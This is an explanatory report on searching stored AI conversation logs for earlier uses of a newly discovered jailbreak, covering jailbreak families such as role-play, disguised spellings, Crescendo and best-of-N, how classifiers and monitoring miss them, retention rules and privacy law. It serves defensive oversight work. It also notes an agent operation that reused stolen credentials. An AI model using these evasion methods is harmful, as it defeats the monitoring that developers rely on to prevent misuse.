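# Searching stored AI conversations for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak

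## What a retrospective search is and why it is run

A retrospective search looks through stored AI conversations for uses of a jailbreak from before the developer discovered it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that the developer's safeguards should have blocked. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use safeguards to stop customers from doing things like writing malware or planning a chemical attack with their models. When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, it has to change its safeguards so that the method stops working, and it may also want to know whether anyone had already used it. To find out, it writes a detector and runs it over conversations stored before the discovery. The detector can be any rule, similarity measure or classifier that marks a conversation as a possible use of the jailbreak.

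### Jailbreaks, safeguards and logs

Most jailbreaks belong to a few families. Kumari, in *Explained*, a primer for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, lists role-play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character not bound by any rules; disguise through odd spellings, coded language or translation; and fabricated examples in which an AI assistant appears to comply. In Crescendo, a technique Microsoft described in 2024, the user starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards restricted material, sometimes in fewer than ten exchanges.

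These jailbreak families leave different traces in stored text. An odd spelling is visible in one message, but a Crescendo conversation may contain no message that looks wrong on its own. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works, and the pattern is visible only when someone looks at the requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the need to look at requests together as a reason for storing them.

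Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that were very probably harmless anyway, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The number of jailbreaks varies by model too. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the safety non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest and none on the two strongest. The test covered only one set of attacks, though, and Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

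So developers combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach they call defence in depth. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Real-time classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, read the request and the answer during the conversation and block what looks harmful. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, to leave a margin for error. Monitoring comes after the conversation, when no user is waiting for a reply, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that classifiers without that time pressure can outperform the real-time ones. Anthropic also restricts or removes accounts, according to its Transparency Hub, a public page about its safety practices.

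A retrospective search is a second round of monitoring on stored conversations, done with knowledge of a newly discovered jailbreak. A working jailbreak has already gotten past the model's training and the real-time classifiers. It may well have gotten past monitoring too, since engineers build monitoring around the harms and methods they already know about.

A retrospective search uses log records. Their layout differs between developers, but a search needs at least the five fields below, filled in for one conversation at Fernway, an invented chat service that handles a million conversations a day.

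| Field | Invented example | Use in a search |
|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts and outputs | An exchange of 14 messages | The detector runs on it, and reviewers judge from it what the user got |
| Account | No. 40417 | Links one user's conversations, and accounts that behave alike |
| Time | 17 August, 09:12 UTC | Dates the use |
| Model version | Fernway 3.2 | Identifies the model and safeguards that the user faced |
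| Classifier scores | 0.31, where Fernway blocks at 0.80 | Shows how close the safeguards came to stopping the exchange |

A month of Fernway's traffic is about thirty million conversations. Nobody can read that, which is why the search needs a detector.

### How the developer finds out

Some developers pay people to report jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that elicited help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for more. It also wrote that its own monitoring "potentially" reveals jailbreaks already in use.

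A developer may also learn of a jailbreak from the press. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A developer that first hears of a method from such a story already knows that someone used it before the discovery, but not for how long or how widely.

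Outside researchers often have trouble reporting jailbreaks to AI developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence of chemical-weapon instructions to SpaceXAI's safety address and received only an automated reply.

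This makes it hard to determine the discovery date, the day the developer first knew of the jailbreak. It is unclear, for example, whether SpaceXAI knew in October 2025. Aliyeva, in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*, reports that the security firm Mindgard emailed the Chinese developer Moonshot AI about jailbreaks on 27 July and again about a week later, and that Moonshot then opened an internal investigation. It is safest to record both the day a report arrived and the day someone on the staff understood it, and to use the second as the discovery date.

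Any delay between discovering the jailbreak and starting the search shortens the searchable period, which is the time before discovery for which conversations are still stored when the search begins. Under a 30-day deletion schedule, like the one Anthropic introduced for its strongest models in June 2026, leaving a report unread for a week reduces that period by nearly a quarter.

### What a patch leaves open

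Patching a jailbreak can be quick. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said many fixes took one to ten days. Staff have a language model write variations on a reported jailbreak, then train a classifier on them. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deploying it could add days. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from people trying to break the safeguards, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. After the dispute over its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic said a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more innocent coding requests.

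All of these figures concern requests still to come. They have no bearing on what people did with the method in the weeks before.

Past use of a jailbreak matters more if attackers tend to find jailbreaks before friendly researchers do. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. It reasoned that an attacker with a private jailbreak would have to find it well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly, and judged this unlikely. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how many people are looking for jailbreaks and how hard they look. Searching stored conversations is one of the few ways to check it against what users actually did. Anthropic's safety policy at the time listed "historical analysis", along with any log retention it required, as an example of monitoring.

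Anthropic already does a partly similar review after a publicly reported act of violence or terrorism, when it looks for harmful Claude outputs related to the incident. A jailbreak search starts from a method rather than an event.

A developer may still prefer not to search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning by legal scholars that a developer which documents its models' risks may help future plaintiffs prove negligence. They offer this as a reason why reports go unanswered, but it applies at least as strongly to a search, which produces a dated list of misuse that the developer missed. The search also puts the conversations of people who did nothing wrong through another round of scanning, and human reviewers read a few of them. For a minor jailbreak, these drawbacks probably outweigh the value of anything the search could find.

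### Who, when and what

Investigators can search stored conversations to find out who used the jailbreak, when it was first used, and what users obtained with it. Each answer serves a different purpose, and a search can answer only some of these questions.

Finding the accounts that used the jailbreak lets the developer act against them. One attacker may spread work over several accounts, so Anthropic investigates across them. The developer could also punish a victim by mistake, because an attacker may be using someone else's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse that ran on credentials stolen from business customers. Some of the accounts will also belong to the developer's own testers.

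Knowing when use began lets the developer measure how long its monitoring missed the method, from first use to discovery. A gap of two days means the monitoring team was nearly keeping up, whereas a gap of five months means the monitoring could not detect a whole kind of attack and needs a different repair.

Working out what users obtained takes the most reading, because a jailbreak often yields less than it seems to. When Anthropic gave outside testers eight questions about chemical weapons, the answers that passed its threshold still scored lower on average than an unguarded model's answers on seven of the eight, though Anthropic notes that testers tended to move on as soon as they passed. The logs show what other users got out of the model, which a bounty report from one researcher does not cover.

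That evidence helps rate the jailbreak's severity. In a July 2026 draft, Anthropic proposed scoring cyber jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can obtain them. Without logs, the last two are mostly guesswork. If five accounts found the method independently, it cannot be very hard to find, and the number of failed attempts before each success directly measures effort.

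The rating also depends on when it is made, because Anthropic measures the gain against the tools available at the time of assessment. In its worked example, a model that finds the Log4Shell software flaw rates as severe in December 2021 and zero today. A rating made when a jailbreak is discovered can therefore understate the severity of its use months earlier, when fewer tools could do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, has since published a similar scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scheme while it is open for comment, until 21 December.

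Governments want all of these answers. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) has called for a US government process that collects reports of jailbreak incidents centrally and assesses their severity. An official who receives such a notice will ask whether anybody has used the jailbreak.

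### What counts as first use

First use is the earliest conversation in which the method, as defined by a written rule, got past the safeguards. Suppose that Fernway discovers a jailbreak on 1 September and its search finds three earlier conversations. On 4 August a user tried the method and the model refused. On 9 August the model answered, but only with material found in any textbook. On 17 August it gave detailed instructions that Fernway prohibits. Monitoring missed the method for 28, 23 or 15 days, depending on which conversation counts as first use.

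The definition excludes 4 August because the safeguards held, although Fernway should record it as the earliest known attempt. The definition doesn't settle the choice between the other two dates, which depends entirely on the written rule. If the team writes the rule after seeing the matches, it knows which wording produces the embarrassing number. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers, who grade their own jailbreaks, already have reason to understate them. Even an honest team will have trouble convincing anyone that it didn't choose the wording to get a better number.

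Something similar happened publicly in 2026, when a well-known jailbreaker posted what he said were forbidden outputs from Fable 5. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, and that others contained general information from public sources. Anthropic may be right about all of this, but a standard that outsiders first hear during a dispute looks as if it was invented for that dispute, even if it wasn't.

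The rule should therefore be written before anyone runs a query. It should specify which features make a prompt an instance of the method, how much a variant (a reworded, translated or restructured version) may differ from the original, what the output must contain, which model versions are in scope, and whether successes by the developer's own testers count.

The search finds the earliest confirmed match, which is the oldest marked conversation that review has shown to be a true use. Even with a perfect rule, this may not be the first use, because the developer may have deleted older conversations or never kept them. Some business customers, for example, have zero data retention (ZDR), a contract setting under which the developer does not keep their prompts and outputs after answering. The search's coverage is the share of all traffic in the searchable period that it can read.

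### The order of work

1. Preserve. Staff suspend scheduled deletion for the conversations that the search may need, and write the rule for first use. Every day of delay removes the oldest day of the record, so this comes even before the legal questions, on the understanding that nobody reads anything yet.
2. Check the law. Lawyers decide whether the developer may hold the data past its normal deletion date, search it for this purpose and show it to reviewers. If the answer is no for some of the traffic, staff release it and the coverage figure falls.
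3. Build. Engineers write the detector and test it on known cases. They need its recall, the share of true uses in the searched traffic that it marks, and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent conversations that it marks.
4. Review. A small group of approved people reads the marked conversations and applies the written rule to each.
5. Date. Analysts start from the earliest confirmed match and estimate how much earlier first use could have been, given the coverage and the recall.
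6. Report. The account team, the people rating severity and any authority that is owed a notice each get the findings they can act on, with the coverage and recall attached, because "we found no earlier use" means little from a search that could read a third of the traffic.

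## Listing the traffic that can still be searched

Before writing a detector, the team has to find out which conversations still exist, who holds them and when each is due for deletion. Even for a single model, conversations through a phone app, a bank's internal software and Amazon's cloud can be stored in three different places with different deletion dates, or not stored at all.

### What developers keep by default

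Developers store conversations to look for misuse and to support product features, such as showing users their past chats. OpenAI calls the misuse records abuse monitoring logs and the product data application state. Anthropic's *Covered Models* and OpenAI's developer documentation included most of the terms below by late November 2026. Covered Models are the models Anthropic considers risky enough to require storing their traffic, which at that point were three versions each of Fable and Mythos.

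| Kind of record | What Anthropic keeps | What OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Prompts and outputs from the Free, Pro and Max plans | ChatGPT chats, under each user's data settings |
| Default business and API traffic | Covered Models: at least 30 days, since 9 June 2026. Other models: whatever the customer's agreement provides | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged content | Longer, during a safety investigation or when the law requires it | Longer, when the law requires it or when needed to protect OpenAI or others from harm |
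| Classifier scores | No separate period stated | Up to 30 days, in the abuse monitoring logs |
| Account and usage metadata | No separate period stated | No period stated |

Anthropic promises to keep Covered Model traffic for at least 30 days, so a team searching it can rely on having a full month. OpenAI promises to keep its abuse monitoring logs for at most 30 days. It could delete them after ten without breaking its terms, so a team there would have to check what the logs contain.

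Product data can go back much further. Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise data indefinitely unless the customer sets a period, and OpenAI keeps what customers store through its Conversations API until someone deletes it. A search of this data might include chats from a year ago, but only from customers who use those products. The team should record the oldest surviving day for each product separately. If it reports one period for the whole company, readers will think the search covered far more of the older traffic than it did.

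Developers also keep content flagged by classifiers or monitoring systems longer than ordinary logs, but it is a poor place to look for a successful jailbreak because a method that worked probably wasn't flagged. These records are more useful for finding failed attempts. An attacker who needed forty tries may have triggered a classifier on the first thirty, and the flagged tries could show that someone was working on the method months before it succeeded.

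The records in storage may differ from what the published terms imply. Anthropic says it deletes Claude Enterprise data some time after the retention period ends, so a few records may survive a little longer than expected. Terms also change. Under Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, which newer terms have replaced, the company deleted consumer chats within 90 days and kept suspect prompts from business customers for 90 days. The quickest way to check what remains is to query each storage system for its oldest record.

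Google and Microsoft both sell access to Claude through their clouds. Anthropic says retained Claude traffic from Google Cloud stays in Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure, the customer sets retention for each subscription. For Google's and Microsoft's own models, a search team has to start with each company's current terms.

### Contracts that keep content out of the logs

OpenAI offers business customers two main ways to keep their text out of its abuse monitoring logs, and both need its approval. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of the logs, but the customer can still use every feature of the platform, including those that store data, so some of the text may survive as application state. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also keeps prompts and responses out of the logs, and it stops the main text endpoints from storing responses even if the customer's software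 asks them to.

OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover batch jobs, uploaded files, fine-tuning data or the Conversations API, so a customer with ZDR may still have text stored in any of them. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse, regardless of the contract, because US law requires it to report them.

Read literally, OpenAI's wording may also allow classifier scores to be kept. OpenAI writes that abuse monitoring logs contain "customer content" and "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs", and that ZDR excludes the customer content. A search would then have times and scores for traffic whose text no longer exists. These can't confirm that the jailbreak was used, but they might show which accounts came close to being blocked. This reading needs OpenAI's confirmation before anyone relies on it.

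Customers can also apply these settings to individual projects. One company might have ZDR for its legal department's software and default logging for its website's chatbot, so the team can't determine from the account number alone whether the text exists.

The missing traffic is also unevenly spread across regions. OpenAI lets customers choose the region where their data is stored, but they need approval for abuse monitoring controls before choosing one outside the United States. A Munich hospital that stores its data in Europe will probably be absent from the ordinary logs, while an Ohio start-up on default settings will be there in full. If a jailbreak first spread among Japanese or Korean users, the logs could be thinnest where it began, so the estimate of first use has to allow for this.

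When a model is sold through a cloud platform, the company that trained it may not hold the traffic. Claude is available on Amazon's cloud in two forms. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data itself, as it does for customers who buy directly. With Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays with Amazon. Anthropic applies the same 30-day requirement to Covered Models on both, but it doesn't say in its retention article whether its staff can run a query on data held by Amazon or Google. A search team should ask the cloud provider early, since agreeing on access may take longer than writing the detector.

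Some companies also build products on Claude and sell them to their own customers. With Anthropic's agreement, they may offer those customers ZDR. Even when a conversation with one of these products is stored, the record may name only the company that built the product, so investigators would need that company's help to find the person behind a jailbreak.

### The 2026 dispute over the 30-day rule

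Before June 2026, large businesses could often get ZDR on a developer's best model. Anthropic ended this for its own strongest models on 9 June, when it released Fable 5 and began requiring 30 days of retention, even from customers who had ZDR on everything else.

Anthropic argues that some attacks, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, look harmless one request at a time. It also names state espionage and data extortion, in which an attacker may split the work into many small tasks. It later added to the list theft of a business customer's credentials, which is hard to notice without knowing what that customer's normal traffic looks like. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents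 and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

OpenAI accepts most of this. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it says that harmful intent often becomes clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and lists attackers who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. But it disagrees with Anthropic about whether the developer needs to hold the text.

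Regulated customers objected mainly to Anthropic storing and reading their data. By Anthropic's account, businesses generally understood why monitoring needs stored traffic. But a bank or law firm that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audit. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own reviewers have the training and clearance to read this material, which Anthropic's reviewers lack. This account comes from customers who helped Anthropic design its solution, so it may understate how many rejected retention altogether.

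Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes an Anthropic report which acknowledged that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule and that it put the company's business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August, ten weeks after the rule took effect, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR and previewed a way to monitor across requests without its staff seeing the text. On 1 September Anthropic announced its own design and gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until that design was ready. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic had already said that it wouldn't impose a similar rule on the latest version of Opus, its other high-end model.

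Commercial pressure seems to have settled the dispute. When the companies announced their designs, neither said how much misuse it had found only by looking across stored requests. Anthropic could presumably have counted, since it had nearly three months of retained traffic by 1 September. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether the benefits of the 30-day rule justified its drawbacks for customers.

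Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, sees a narrower difference between the companies. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's August preview, he argues that any system that detects behaviour over time has to retain some information, and that the companies really disagree about how much raw text the developer needs beyond its alerts. He adds that OpenAI's design does not provide a forensic record, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. In his view, ZDR shifts the work of investigating to the customer.

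Retrospective searches provide a different reason for storing traffic from the one both companies argued about. A role-play jailbreak can fit in a single message. A classifier reading one request at a time would have caught it if anyone had known what to look for. Since nobody did, it can be found a month later only if the message was kept. A system that scans traffic for patterns as it arrives and saves only its alerts might catch every best-of-N attack and still be useless for finding earlier uses of the role-play jailbreak.

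### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's replacement for holding the data itself. It entered public beta on 23 November 2026 and works roughly like this:

1. The customer provides storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log.
2. When the customer's software sends a request, the system writes an encrypted record to that storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
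3. Software from Anthropic, which the cloud service runs, scans the stored records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or use of stolen credentials.
4. If the software finds something, it opens a Safety Case, which contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the transcripts concerned, but none of their text.
5. The customer's security team investigates. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, writes that the team then reports back to Anthropic, which itself receives only monitoring metadata.

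The beta leaves out a good deal of traffic. Exame reports that EFS on Anthropic's own platform covers requests through the Messages API, the ordinary route for sending a prompt, but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. Customers on Microsoft Foundry have to wait for a later phase. The temporary ZDR that Anthropic granted in September may still apply to customers who haven't moved to EFS. Where it does, Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on requests but stores nothing that could be searched later.

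Anthropic hasn't said in its announcements whether it could run a detector written today over last month's records. Nothing in the design seems to rule it out, since the software already decrypts and reads stored records. Much depends on how far back each scan goes. Anthropic says the scans cover "a rolling window of traffic" but doesn't give its length, and Jon Turow, its head of safeguards for its strongest models, told Metz only that they were occasional 15-minute scans. With a 30-day window, a detector installed on Monday could cover the whole past month, but a one-day window would leave older records unread in the customer's account until the customer deletes them.

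If the detector does run and flags a conversation from three weeks ago, the customer gets the case and Anthropic gets an alert, but nobody at Anthropic may read the conversation. The customer's reviewers must therefore confirm the match, and they would need Anthropic's written rule for first use and a description of the jailbreak detailed enough to apply it. Some developers will hesitate to send that description to hundreds of companies before the patch is complete.

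It isn't clear whether the customer can read the conversation. Exame reports that EFS stores the records in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly, while Abdullahi says the security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Both may be right if the team is supposed to look up the identifiers in the company's own application logs. In that case, a customer without such logs couldn't check an alert. Anthropic has also promised not to train classifiers on this data, so even a confirmed match couldn't be used to train a better detector.

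Reports differ on whether the customer may delete the records early. The Stack wrote in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Metz reported when the beta opened that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days. Metz's account is later and comes partly from an interview with Turow, so it is probably more reliable on the contract terms. A customer that controls the storage and the keys could still delete the records sooner, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether its software would detect this.

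### Private Safety Processing, Private Retention and Safety Retention

OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it previewed in August. Software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests and sends OpenAI an alert with a category and a severity. The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff don't see the text of the conversation even after a flag, but the customer can choose to share it to appeal or to help with an investigation.

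OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By 23 November, its developer documentation described ZDR with PSP as an option for customers who provided their own storage and met further technical conditions, which OpenAI lists in a separate setup guide. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the white paper for more about its private arrangements. It hasn't said in the documentation how many customers have switched.

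OpenAI also lists two arrangements that apply when it decides that a customer can't have ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring on a particular model. It has to tell the customer in writing beforehand.

Under Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI uses only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may keep and read content that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a possible policy violation. Safety Retention doesn't affect the rest of the customer's traffic.

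OpenAI holds the Private Retention data, so this traffic looks like the easiest of these to search. But if no human may read the matches, OpenAI could count and date them, though it couldn't confirm any of them. If many were false, nobody could interpret the count.

OpenAI may not be storing everything. Its notes on the Decisions API state that flagged content and a sample of requests may be retained for automated safety review, and that the same Private Retention policy applies to its main Responses API. A successful jailbreak usually isn't flagged, so it would be stored only if it fell in the sample. If the sample were 5% of requests, a search would miss about 95% of the single-request uses that the classifiers had overlooked. OpenAI doesn't give the actual rate in those notes.

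Safety Retention is almost no help in finding earlier uses of a new jailbreak, because it begins after written notice and saves only what the classifiers already recognise. Once OpenAI adds a detector for the jailbreak, Safety Retention can catch the customer's next use, but it can't recover the earlier ones.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI hasn't said in its announcement or general terms whether a new detector would read old records in the customer's own storage, or how long the customer must keep them. In August it also described a version in which OpenAI stores the content and the customer controls the keys. A customer could presumably end any search of that content by withdrawing its key, whatever retention period was agreed.

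Searching may become even harder. Metz reports that OpenAI is alpha testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model is processing them. Any search would then depend on software that OpenAI had placed inside the sealed system. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, calls safety guardrails for this kind of computing "an open area of exploration".

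A developer should count traffic in old customer-held records as unsearched until it can show that its new detectors run on those records and that someone can check the matches. This will make coverage look worse for the companies whose customers care most about privacy, but it is better than counting unexamined traffic as searched.

### Freezing deletion

Scheduled deletion removes the oldest day first, which is the worst order for dating a jailbreak's first use. Losing the oldest day of a 30-day record could erase the first use, while Fernway would still have a good chance of finding early uses if it lost the same amount of text at random.

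An engineer should suspend deletion as soon as someone understands the report, even if nobody yet knows which customers or model versions are affected. If the freeze turns out to be too broad, the engineer can easily release the extra data. The freeze should cover every field the search will need, including the account, time, model version and classifier scores, because different systems may delete these on different schedules. A conversation without its time stamp is nearly useless for dating earlier uses of the jailbreak. Users may also ask the developer to delete particular chats during the freeze, and the lawyers have to decide which of those requests it must honour.

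A freeze also keeps conversations that ordinary users expected to be deleted when they typed them. Anthropic's terms let it keep Covered Model data past 30 days when the data is subject to a safety investigation. OpenAI's terms let it keep logs longer when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm. Both companies probably had particular accounts in mind for these exceptions. Holding a billion conversations because perhaps fifty of them contain a jailbreak would be a much broader use of the exceptions, and the law may or may not support it.

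If the lawyers won't allow a general freeze, engineers can write a rough detector, run it on the oldest day first, keep whatever it marks and let the rest expire on schedule. They would have to work quickly, but given how fast Anthropic's staff built new classifiers in 2025, a first version within a day may be possible. Any early use the rough detector misses will be deleted, so a better detector the next week couldn't find it.

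The developer can't suspend deletion of records in a customer's own storage, so it has to ask the customer to do so. A customer that takes a week to answer may lose a week of records. The request doesn't have to describe the jailbreak, so the developer can send it on the first day, long before it is comfortable sharing the details.

In the calculations from here on, Fernway handles 50 million conversations a day instead of the one million in the log example. It stores 80% of them, or 40 million a day, for 30 days, and stores nothing from the other 20%, which come from customers with ZDR. Its staff discover the jailbreak on 1 September and freeze deletion at the start of 3 September, when the oldest surviving conversations are from 4 August.

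The searchable period before the discovery is the retention period minus the delay, so 30 − 2 = 28 days, from 4 to 31 August. Users had 50 million × 28 = 1.4 billion conversations in that period, and Fernway stored 80% of them, or 1.12 billion. Coverage is therefore 80% if Fernway can search everything it stored. Fernway also has 80 million conversations from 1 and 2 September, which can show whether people kept using the jailbreak after the discovery but not when it was first used.

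Fernway lost 80 million conversations from 2 and 3 August because of the two-day delay, and would have lost more if the delay had been longer. Fernway's three conversations from August were the refused attempt on the 4th, the harmless textbook answer on the 9th and the detailed prohibited instructions on the 17th.

| Freeze begins | Oldest surviving day | Searchable period | Stored conversations | August conversations still there |
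|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 2 August | 30 days | 1.20 billion | 4, 9 and 17 August |
| 3 September | 4 August | 28 days | 1.12 billion | 4, 9 and 17 August |
| 8 September | 9 August | 23 days | 0.92 billion | 9 and 17 August |
| 17 September | 18 August | 14 days | 0.56 billion | None |

In the example, the refused attempt avoids deletion by one day. If Fernway had spent two weeks deciding whether the report was serious and then frozen deletion on 17 September, its staff could have searched more than half a billion conversations with a perfect detector and found none of the three.

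## Checking what privacy law allows

Fernway has paused the deletion of stored conversations, and its lawyers must now decide whether it may keep them, search them for the jailbreak, let staff read the matches and store those matches afterwards. Much depends on where each user lives, so suppose Fernway has users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes almost every conversation linked to an account. The UK has its own amended version. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main laws to check there are two older statutes, the Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act.

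### Keeping conversations past their deletion date

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. The commentary *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)* points out that nobody can work out a storage period without a specified purpose. Fernway should therefore write down a specific purpose on the day it freezes deletion, such as "to find uses of the jailbreak from before 1 September" rather than "in case we need it". The freeze then ends when the search does, because the purpose no longer applies.

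If the search runs until 24 September, Fernway will be holding 840 million conversations (21 days at 40 million a day) that it would normally have deleted. It can reduce that number, because the freeze needn't cover conversations from after the discovery. If engineers establish that the method works only on Fernway 3.2, they can also release conversations with every other version from the freeze.

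Fernway also needs a legal basis for keeping the data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, and consent is no use here, since an attacker would refuse it. The likeliest basis is legitimate interests, which TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* describes as an assessment in three steps:

1. Name a concrete interest. "Improving our products" is too vague. Finding out who obtained weapons instructions through a known method is specific enough.
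2. Show that the processing is necessary. Old uses of the jailbreak exist only in old conversations, so Fernway has a good argument, provided that it has released whatever it doesn't need.
3. Balance the interest against the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it is.

A search is most likely to fail at the balancing step. Nearly everyone in those 840 million conversations did nothing wrong, and Fernway had told them it would delete their chats after 30 days. In favor of the search, software would scan almost all of the text, people would read very little of it, and users of a chatbot can reasonably expect some checking for misuse. The severity of the jailbreak should decide the outcome. A method that unlocks help with biological weapons probably justifies a few extra weeks of storage, but one that makes the model swear doesn't.

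Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company that needs to process data to detect, investigate or prevent crime does not have to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. It must still show that the processing is necessary, and many uses of jailbreaks are not crimes.

All this assumes that Fernway is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, as it is for its consumer app. When a bank runs an internal assistant on Fernway's model, the bank is normally the controller, and Fernway is a processor, which may act only on the bank's documented instructions. Under Article 28, a processor that starts choosing its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing and takes on a controller's duties. Fernway's lawyers need to read the data-processing agreement before they freeze the bank's traffic for long. They can rely on the agreement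 if it lets Fernway keep data for safety investigations. Otherwise, they should ask the bank for permission and end the freeze if it refuses.

American law is looser on this point. California's consumer privacy law limits storage to what is reasonably necessary, but lets a business refuse a deletion request when it needs the data for security. However, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise to delete as deception, so Fernway's published terms need to include an exception for investigations before Fernway relies on one.

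### When a law or a court requires storage

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs, but only for high-risk AI systems. These are mostly used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, or built into regulated products. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so Fernway can't cite the Act as a reason to keep its consumer chats.

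The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to apply in August 2026, as Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted before the change, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

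After that, the logs may help a few searches. A company that screens job applicants with Fernway's model would have six months of records, while Fernway would have only 30 days. But Article 12 concerns events, such as when the system ran and what went wrong, so the logs may not contain the text a detector needs.

Courts can lengthen storage much more abruptly. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Willison noted at the time that the order included supposedly temporary chats. According to Gülen (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 26 June.

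OpenAI wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the preservation order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. The order didn't affect ZDR traffic because OpenAI had no records of it to preserve.

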